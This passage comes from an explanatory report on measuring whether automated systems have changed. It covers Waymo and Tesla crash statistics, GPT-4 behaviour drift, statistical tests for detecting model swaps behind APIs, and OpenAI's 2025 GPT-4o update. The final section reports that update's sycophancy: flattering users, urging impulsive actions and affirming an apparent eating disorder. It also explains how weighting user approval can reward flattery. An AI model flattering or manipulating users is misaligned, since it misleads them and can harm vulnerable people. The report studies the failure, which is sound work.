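| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
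| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a standard calculation that accounts for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for error in the human baseline rate.

The count of three serious crashes may be too low, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get a report in time. But even nine serious crashes would be 84% fewer than expected.

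Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, so these crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS data through 2024, the other driver ran into the Waymo in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes.

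### Working out the uncertainty

The IIHS study gives enough detail to check its main comparison by hand. Waymo had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, and human drivers had 901,525 in 221,992 million miles:

$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{64 / 49.957}{901{,}525 / 221{,}992} = \frac{1.28}{4.06} = 0.32$$

For rare events, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm depends almost entirely on the two crash counts:

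$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{64} + \frac{1}{901{,}525}} \approx 0.125$$

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.125), or 1.28, gives a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which means 60% to 75% fewer crashes. More human data would hardly narrow this interval because nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes. Waymo's rate in Austin was about 3% higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there.

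The interval covers chance alone. Counting every report, or only the clear cases, moves the ratio to 1.83 or 0.12, both far outside it.

### Disputes over the baseline

Waymo and IIHS disagree most about San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and IIHS found 35% fewer crashes overall. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, but their injury rates for human drivers are also very different.

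| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's baseline | The same without the correction for unreported crashes | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The correction explains almost the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but little of it in San Francisco. The most likely reason is that IIHS used the entire urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars work. Waymo's choice seems fairer, but it makes the result depend heavily on the weighting. If we use the IIHS rate and correct it for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco falls from 90% to about 64%, which is still large.

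Another objection is that average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider it equally legitimate to compare automated cars with how people actually drive and with how well they could drive. In other research, Waymo has compared its software with an attentive, sober driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

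Taxi and ride-hailing drivers might be a better match. Waymo says that no public data cover these drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. However, Chen and Shladover used some data on human Uber drivers in San Francisco in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They relied on Waymo's reports to a California regulator, which covered only about one million driverless miles, too few for a firm conclusion about injuries.

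Driverless cars often travel empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the drop in injury crashes.

### Who did the research

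Waymo employees wrote most of these studies, and the company also helped with the insurance work. It publishes its mileage and the federal report number of each crash it counts so that others can repeat the analysis. The IIHS researchers classified the crashes themselves and built their own human baseline.

They still depended on Waymo's mileage and its descriptions of the crashes. Two of them, Teoh and Kidd, had also written guidelines for such studies with researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025, *RAVE checklist*). So the study isn't fully independent, but false mileage is unlikely to explain the result. Waymo would have had to report about three times its real mileage to hide a crash rate equal to human drivers'.

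### Changing software and routes

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software and hardware. The company correctly notes that recent miles dominate the totals because its fleet has grown so quickly, and that smaller samples would give less certain results. However, a running total can still hide a recent decline in performance.

Outsiders can partly get around the limits of a running total by subtracting one release of the data from the next. Waymo's figures through March 2026 imply 156 injury crashes in 220.6 million miles, or 0.71 per million. The next three months added 27 crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million (95% interval 0.35 to 0.78), though late changes to earlier reports could slightly affect this estimate. There is no sign that safety worsened. However, if the crash rate had doubled in those three months, the running total would still have shown a reduction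 of about 78% compared with human drivers.

The baseline changes as well. San Francisco's human injury rate was 7.25 per million miles in the March data and 6.71 in the June data. The rate is weighted by where Waymo's cars drive, so it probably fell because Waymo expanded into areas with fewer crashes, not because people became safer drivers in three months. A change in Waymo's percentage can therefore come from its driving, its routes or both.

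### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles in the study would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with about a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo had none, but this is very weak evidence that its cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

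The mileage needed depends on how large the real difference is. These estimates use the same human rate.

| Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes | Miles for an 80% chance of showing that it is lower |
|---|---|
| 80% below the human rate | about 400 million |
| 50% below | about 1.2 billion |
| 20% below | more than 8 billion |

A company with no fatal crashes would need to drive about 170 million miles before its fatal crash rate could be meaningfully compared with that of human drivers, and one with three would need about 400 million. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries and says it hasn't driven far enough to do so. But it has already published a human baseline, which makes it harder to pick a favorable one once the results are in. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated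 human rates for 50 urban areas for use in later comparisons.

### Tesla's recall by software update

Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving system are harder to evaluate. In the cars Tesla sells, a person must watch the road and be ready to take over, so a crash rate measures the car and the driver together. Tesla also updates the software remotely.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after several crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was an update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver.

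In April 2024, NHTSA closed that investigation and opened another into whether the update had worked. By early May, it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. Owners had to switch on part of the update themselves, and drivers could easily switch it off. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems but weren't part of the recall, so a before-and-after comparison would mix their effects with those of the recall update. More than a year later, NHTSA had not announced a conclusion.

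Twenty crashes don't show that the remedy failed, because the number expected without it depends on how far people drove on Autopilot. The crash rate per mile could also mislead. Suppose it fell from 40 to 30 crashes per billion Autopilot miles. Drivers might be paying more attention, or the warnings might have annoyed them into switching Autopilot off on difficult roads, where they now crash just as often driving manually. Counting all crashes per car, with or without Autopilot, would help distinguish these explanations. Tesla could also have sent the update to a random half of its cars a few weeks early, though delaying a safety fix for the other half would be hard to defend.

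### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Tesla updated the software the same week, so many of the cars may soon have been running a different version from the one in the reports.

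An investigation like this can find a defect without a crash rate. If the same software repeatedly enters intersections on a red light, NHTSA can ask for a fix without knowing how many red lights the software stopped for. But the agency would need that number to judge whether the fix made violations rarer.

In June 2026, NHTSA began a special investigation of a Tesla that hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, reportedly while driver assistance was in use. The agency has opened nearly 50 such investigations of Teslas since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In October it was reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's Robotaxis of speeding in school zones. The agency puts that fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

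### What the federal crash reports can support

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or driverless cars if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The agency mainly wanted to find defects, and the order suits that purpose better than comparing companies. Companies can report only the crashes they know about. NHTSA found in its Autopilot investigation that Tesla mostly received automatic crash data when an airbag deployed, which happens in about 18% of police-reported crashes. A carmaker with better sensors and data links could therefore appear to have more crashes.

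The reports also need extensive cleaning. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from companies running driverless or test cars. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, then excluded incidents on private property or during manual driving, events that weren't crashes, and two incomplete reports, which left 736. They judged that a person would or might have reported only 159 of these to the police. Companies had also blacked out parts of nearly all the written descriptions, and sometimes all of the text.

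An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025, added minimum levels of property damage for reporting a crash, closer to those for human drivers. This will make future comparisons easier but creates a break in the data. If the new rule had excluded every crash that Teoh and colleagues considered too minor, the number of reports would have fallen by 78% with no change in driving. The amendment also removed zip codes from the form, and NHTSA restored them that September.

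Researchers can study which kinds of crash occur even without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company in the federal data, but its results don't show crash rates. For example, if a fleet cuts intersection crashes by 90% and rear-end crashes by 40%, rear-end crashes become a larger share of the total even though both kinds are rarer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats incident reports as a way to notice safety problems and considers studies that account for mileage stronger evidence for comparisons.

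Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month, by place and by whether a human was supervising. Anyone could then calculate a crash rate for each fleet. Their proposal doesn't include mileage by software version, which an evaluator would need to tell whether an update had made the cars safer.

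## Changes in GPT-4 and how outsiders detect a changed model

A commercial language model is easier to retest than a car, because anyone with an account can send it the same questions again and compare the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models then behind ChatGPT, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Both models are long outdated, but the dispute over the results still shows how hard it is to tell a changed model from a worse one.

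Chen and colleagues had a baseline, unlike most evaluators in the earlier cases. OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model, offered two snapshots (fixed versions) of each model, from March and June 2023, so the researchers could give both versions the same questions. OpenAI openly identified the snapshots as different versions, so the study didn't uncover a silent update, but OpenAI had not explained how the June update would affect the model's behavior.

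| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Tells whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counts the "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answers sensitive questions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answers opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writes code that runs as delivered and passes the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Answers questions that need several lookups | 1.2% | 37.8% |
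| Answers US medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

(A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) An eighth task, visual puzzles, showed a gain of about two points. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction, and its accuracy on primes rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

These changes were too large to be random variation between runs. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey answers between March and June, while asking the same version twice changed only 3% to 7% of them.

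### The dispute over prime numbers

The study's first draft reported a much larger drop. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 answered correctly for 97.6% of 500 numbers in March and only 2.4% in June. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though neither can do the task. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. In their view, both versions were guessing and differed only in which answer they guessed.

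They argue more broadly that a model's capability differs from its behavior. A model gets most of its capabilities from its initial training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Companies then adjust its behavior with fine-tuning, a cheaper round of further training, which can change whether a given prompt brings out an ability the model already has. A lower score after an update may therefore mean that users need a different prompt.

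The revised study added 500 composite numbers, so answering "prime" every time or "composite" every time would score 50%. With these numbers included, the March version scored 84.0% and the June version 51.1%, as the table shows. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, which supports what Narayanan and Kapoor said about June. The March score seems to contradict them, since it is well above 50%.

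But a model could also score about 84% by calling every number that is even or ends in 5 composite and everything else prime. The revised test drew its composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, so the model would get those and all the primes right. The rule would fail on every composite in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because they had removed all numbers with a factor below 30, leaving only the hardest 5% or so of composites. The match could be a coincidence. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and judged the logic mostly sound. Still, some of its answers fit the rule: it correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175, but wrongly claimed that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

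GPT-4 clearly changed in how it responded to the instruction to think step by step. In March, this instruction raised its accuracy on primes from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it made no difference, because the model skipped the steps and gave a one-word answer. The average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this.

### Code in the wrong format

The coding result had a similar explanation. The prompt asked for code only, and the test sent the response directly to an automatic judge. The June version added formatting marks around its code, which display well in a chat window but stop the program from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure and never checked whether the code itself was correct.

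The revision answers this by also scoring the code after removing the extra text.

| GPT-4's code | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 52% | 10% |
| After removing the extra text | 52% | 70% |

Correcting for formatting turns the apparent collapse into an improvement. Formatting also distorted another result in the opposite direction. GPT-4 scored only 1.2% in March on questions that need several lookups, partly because the software around the model could not read answers in the wrong format. In one example, the model had found the correct answer, but the software returned an error message.

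The revised study attributes much of the drift to GPT-4 following instructions less faithfully, which is close to what the study's critics had said. Neither side found evidence of lost ability, and both agree that a change in behavior can do damage. If a company fed GPT-4's code directly into another program, its success rate would have fallen from 52% to 10% overnight, even though the code itself had improved. That July, OpenAI acknowledged that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse."

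### How many prompts reveal a small decline

A fall from 84% to 51% shows up after a few dozen questions. Most users worry about smaller declines, which need far more.

Suppose an evaluator gives n prompts to the old version and n different prompts to the new one, and both versions have an accuracy close to p. Each measured accuracy has a variance of p(1−p)/n, so the standard error of the difference between them is

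$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true decline δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed estimate comes out more than 0.84 standard errors too low only 20% of the time. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × SE and solving for n gives

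$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 3-point decline from 80% accuracy requires about 2,800 prompts for each version (0.32 × 7.84 / 0.0009). Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) develops a more general formula for language model tests.

| Decline from 80% | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 250 |
| 5 points | 1,000 |
| 3 points | 2,800 |
| 1 point | 25,000 |

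The number of prompts needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a decline a third as large takes nine times as many. Chen and colleagues' coding test had only 50 problems. The score rose from 52% to 70%, or from 26 solved problems to 35, and treating the two versions as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.06. The extra text clearly caused the apparent collapse, but it is less certain that the code improved.

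### When reusing the same prompts helps

An evaluator can often detect a change with fewer prompts by giving both versions the same ones. In an invented example, accuracy falls from 80% to 77% on 1,000 shared prompts.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 735 | 65 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 165 |

The 900 prompts on which both versions were right or both were wrong reveal nothing about which is better. Among the other 100, the new version lost 65 and gained 35. If the versions were equally good, these would split about evenly. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how uneven the split is:

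$$\frac{(65-35)^2}{65+35} = 9$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.003. If the evaluator had compared 80% with 77% as if they came from different prompts, the p-value would have been about 0.10, and the decline would have looked like noise.

The saving depends on f, the share of prompts on which exactly one version is right. The formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2(f-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If exactly one of the two versions succeeds on 10% of the prompts, about 860 shared prompts are enough to detect the 3-point decline. If the versions' successes were unrelated, that share would be 32%, and the evaluator would again need 2,800 prompts. Reusing prompts therefore helps most when the new version is a slight modification of the old one and mostly fails on the same prompts. On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June, so at most 12.2% switched between right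 and wrong. Detecting the exam's 4.2-point decline would take at most about 530 shared prompts, compared with nearly 1,200 separate ones for each version.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues applied this approach at Amazon to models that engineers had modified to run faster. In a typical case, with an accuracy of 50% and 10% of the prompts flipping, pairing reduces the variance to a fifth. They also suggest dropping prompts that are unlikely to flip, since these add computation without helping to detect a decline. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general, because it gives more precision without extra data.

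It is easy to miscalculate how many prompts a comparison needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which distinguishing 65% from 60% requires 1,028 shared prompts. Misusing some common calculators gives half that number, which would leave a team with only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

Pairing also requires the old version's result on every prompt, so an evaluator who kept only the total score can't pair the results. They may be unable to rerun the old version, because OpenAI kept its 2023 snapshots available for only a few months.

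### Testing only whether the output has changed

Repeating an accuracy test every day soon gets expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Several research groups have therefore developed tests that compare two samples of output without marking the answers. These tests calculate how unlikely the difference between the samples would be if both came from the same source.

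Gao, Liang and Guestrin at Stanford proposed one of these in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Researchers at the University of Rennes and other French institutions published two more, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). The newest is for customers of resellers and comes from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026). In the table, an endpoint is one company's service for one model.

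| Test | Access needed | Cost of one check | Results on live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and a trusted or earlier sample | About 2 cents | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published model |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of possible words | About 0.002 cents | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints |
| Border inputs | Text | About 0.03 cents | 8 changes on 53 endpoints |
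| Reseller test | Text, and a trusted endpoint for the same model | 0.3 to 5 cents | None yet |

The first three costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the last is the range for four newer models.

### Model Equality Testing

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually picks each one partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt often differ even if the model hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues' test checks whether answers from two sources differ from each other more than answers from the same source do.

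The test first scores how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. This score is called a kernel, written k. If P is the reference model and Q is the service under test, the distance between them is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity of two answers from the same source, and the last uses one answer from each source. Suppose a prompt asks for a color in one word. The reference model answers "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the service answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%. The probability of a match is 0.50 for two reference answers, 0.68 for two answers from the service, and 0.50 for one of each. The distance is 0.50 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.18. It would be zero if the two sources had the same distribution of answers.

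Small samples produce some distance by chance. To find out how much, the evaluator can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the distance again. After many splits, the p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the original distance.

With 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models the researchers had altered in known ways. Some had a hidden statistical mark in their text. Others were quantized, which means their numbers were stored less precisely to make them cheaper to run. The test nearly always detected a swap for an unrelated model but detected swaps between closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

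In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), so the researchers could run the original themselves and compare. They flagged 11 endpoints as different from the original, including all of Perplexity's. Some differed more from the original than a different model would have. Chance can't explain this many failures, because an endpoint failed only if at least half of ten repeated tests showed a difference at the 1% significance level.

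The reason for the failures is less clear. Perplexity's answers varied less than the original model's, so Perplexity might have been running the correct model with a different randomness setting. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Log-probability tracking

Before choosing a token, a model calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which are far more informative than the chosen token alone. If a token's probability changes from 50% to 52%, the change is visible immediately in these values but would take thousands of answers to notice in the text.

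The procedure is very simple. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities. It repeats this several times, averages the values for each token, and compares the averages with earlier ones:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{before}} - \bar a_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

Here m is the number of tokens and each a is an average log probability. With two tokens, if one average moves from −0.50 to −0.53 and the other from −1.20 to −1.15, S is 0.04. The probabilities fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so random splits are again needed to show how large S gets by chance.

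The researchers tested the method on 290 altered copies of five fairly small models. Its AUROC for telling altered copies from originals was 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Model Equality Testing and 0.88 for a test of 100 algebra questions. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a GPT-4.1 endpoint every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 and $332 for the other two.

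The main limitation is access, since only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for these services, returned log probabilities. A service can also make the check more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter.

The team monitored 189 endpoints hourly, some of them for more than four months. An ordinary 5% test run every hour would have produced over 400 false alarms per endpoint a year, so they counted a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. That left 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which customers might expect to be the most stable.

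Nobody has confirmed what the changes were. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Border inputs

The second French method gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It relies on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable token, so most prompts give the same first token every time. A border input is a prompt for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable, so tiny fluctuations in the computation decide which one appears.

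A model gives each token a score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits divided by the temperature determines how often the model picks one token over the other. Suppose an update raises one of two tied logits by 0.001. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.02%, a change nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.0001, it rises to more than 99.99%. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to a small change grows without limit if there is a tie and disappears if there is not.

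To find border inputs, the monitor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to set a baseline. Each later check sends the five prompts three times each. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three responses will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

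The method had an AUROC of 0.9 in laboratory tests, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, so the method can't be used on all of them. Prompts found for one model also rarely work on another, so each model needs a new search.

In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer model twice its size. This is better evidence than the earlier survey had because the company itself documented the cause. The trial's rate was about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the earlier rate, but it is based on only eight changes, and the researchers had deliberately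 chosen cheap endpoints.

### A test for customers of resellers

Resellers, also called relays, offer many companies' models through one account. A dishonest reseller could charge for an expensive model and send the requests to a cheap one. If the expensive model's weights are secret, customers can't run it themselves, but they can usually buy a sample of its answers from the company that made it and compare those with the reseller's.

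Miao and colleagues use five questions that each ask for a choice from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models strongly tend to pick certain options, even when the prompt asks for a random one. The tester first collects 1,000 answers to each question from the official service, which costs up to about a dollar and is needed only once. For each audit, the tester then collects 50 answers to each question from the reseller.

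Suppose the official service picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, and the reseller does so in 20 of 50. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both services chose each number at the same rate, gives a p-value of 0.005. The method then combines the p-values from all five questions so that one strong result can count even if the other questions show no difference. If the other four p-values were all 0.5, the combined one would be about 0.025, still low enough to reject the claim that the services behave alike.

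The researchers tried the method on 16 current models, which gave 240 possible swaps. For the four models they studied in most detail, an audit of 250 requests was correct more than 99.5% of the time. They also used stored answers to simulate a reseller that swaps models for only some requests, and estimated the share of swapped requests fairly well. These tests used known models under controlled conditions, so they don't measure how common cheating is.

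### What an alarm leaves unknown

Most users want to know whether a model got better or worse. None of the four tests can show this, because each gives the same result if the old and new samples are swapped. A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in quality. Gao and colleagues compared distances with differences in accuracy on a coding test and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39). In some cases, two services gave very different answers that were nearly all wrong.

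The tests also can't identify what caused a change. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the result. If a computer kept only two significant digits, (100 + 4) + 4 would give 100, while 100 + (4 + 4) would give 110. New hardware, new software or a different number of simultaneous users can change the order and slightly shift the model's output probabilities, even though its weights are the same. A sufficiently sensitive test will detect this shift.

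Such a change is often but not always harmless. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that switching only the software that runs a model could shift benchmark scores enough to change the ranking of models. For this reason, Chauvin's team argues that providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its cause. Such disclosure seems right for researchers who need to reproduce a result, but customers who get an alarm after every hardware upgrade may soon ignore the alarms.

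False accusations are a more serious risk when the test is meant to catch cheating. Miao and colleagues changed an endpoint's settings but kept the same model. When they required DeepSeek's model to answer in lowercase or in a fixed data format, the test rejected it in at least 99% of audits. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on 26 live endpoints that they had reason to think were honest. One belonged to the model's developer, which applies a setting that discourages repetition. Before the researchers allowed for such settings, their test would have flagged this endpoint in 27% of audits.

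After they allowed for a wide range of legitimate settings, the false-alarm rate was at most 7% on all these endpoints. The same allowance makes real swaps easier to miss, and it made an adapted version of Gao's test useless for catching a provider that swaps models on 10% of requests. Mei and colleagues' method caught most such swaps with 200 requests, but it needs the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on GPT or Claude. It also almost never caught one deployment of the model's previous release when the answers were long.

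An alarm is therefore most useful as a reason to run a proper accuracy test. That test needs results from before the change, but the old version may no longer be available when the alarm goes off. A customer who wants to know whether an update made things worse should save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts while the model is still working well. Otherwise, the customer may have to rely on the provider's explanation, if it publishes one.

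### Whether a provider could treat test queries differently

A provider sees every request and could in principle recognize a test, since the same one-letter prompt every hour or 50 identical requests to pick a color doesn't look like ordinary use. A dishonest provider could then send the tester answers from the advertised model and send everyone else answers from a cheaper one. Miao and colleagues list this among the problems they haven't solved, and point out that the share of swapped requests in an audit may differ from the share in normal traffic.

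Tests that resemble ordinary use are harder for a provider to recognize. Mei and colleagues draw on real conversations, coding tasks and math problems, and send each prompt only once. Border inputs are partly protected because each tester finds their own, so there is no standard list to look for, but the prompts are still unusually short and repetitive. Chauvin's team thinks that treating test prompts specially would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The risk to reputation may deter a large company more than an anonymous reseller.

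A provider could treat test queries differently from other requests, which mainly weakens results that find no change. A provider that wants to hide a model swap has no reason to make its test answers look different, so a test that finds a difference is still good evidence that something changed. A test that finds none shows only that the tester's own requests got consistent answers. None of the studies reports catching a provider treating test queries differently, but none was designed to look for it.

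## Declines that ChatGPT's and Claude's makers missed

Unlike outside testers, the makers of commercial language models know when they changed something, can keep old versions for comparison, and can give two versions to different users at the same time. Even so, their own tests didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from releasing changes that made their products worse. Most of the evidence about the three incidents below comes from the companies. Their accounts include some embarrassing admissions, which makes them more believable, but outsiders can't check most of the details.

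### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. By April 27, the company had concluded from early usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it praised and agreed with people whether or not they deserved it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations and received lines celebrating hunger.

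Late on Sunday, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update changed several things, including how the model used memory and more recent data. It also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the responses are rated using several reward signals. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

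In a simplified version with two signals, Q rates the quality of a response, A rates how much users would approve of it, and w is the weight on approval:

$$R = (1-w)Q + wA$$

Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 5 and 9.

| Weight on approval | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
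| 0% | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| 15% | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| 45% | 6.65 | 6.80 |

If a team tests three changes separately, and each adds 15 percentage points to the weight on approval, the honest answer still scores well above the flattering one in each test. When the team combines the changes, the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI thinks something similar happened with its update. Each part had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the user ratings, so the ratings are the most likely cause, but not a proven one.

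### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the update, using fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math and coding. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users. Neither the evaluations nor the safety tests checked for sycophancy, although some of the company's researchers were studying related problems.

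OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of people used the new version while others kept the old one. The company compared the two groups' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. The people with the new version seemed to like it.

Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before its release, had said that the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

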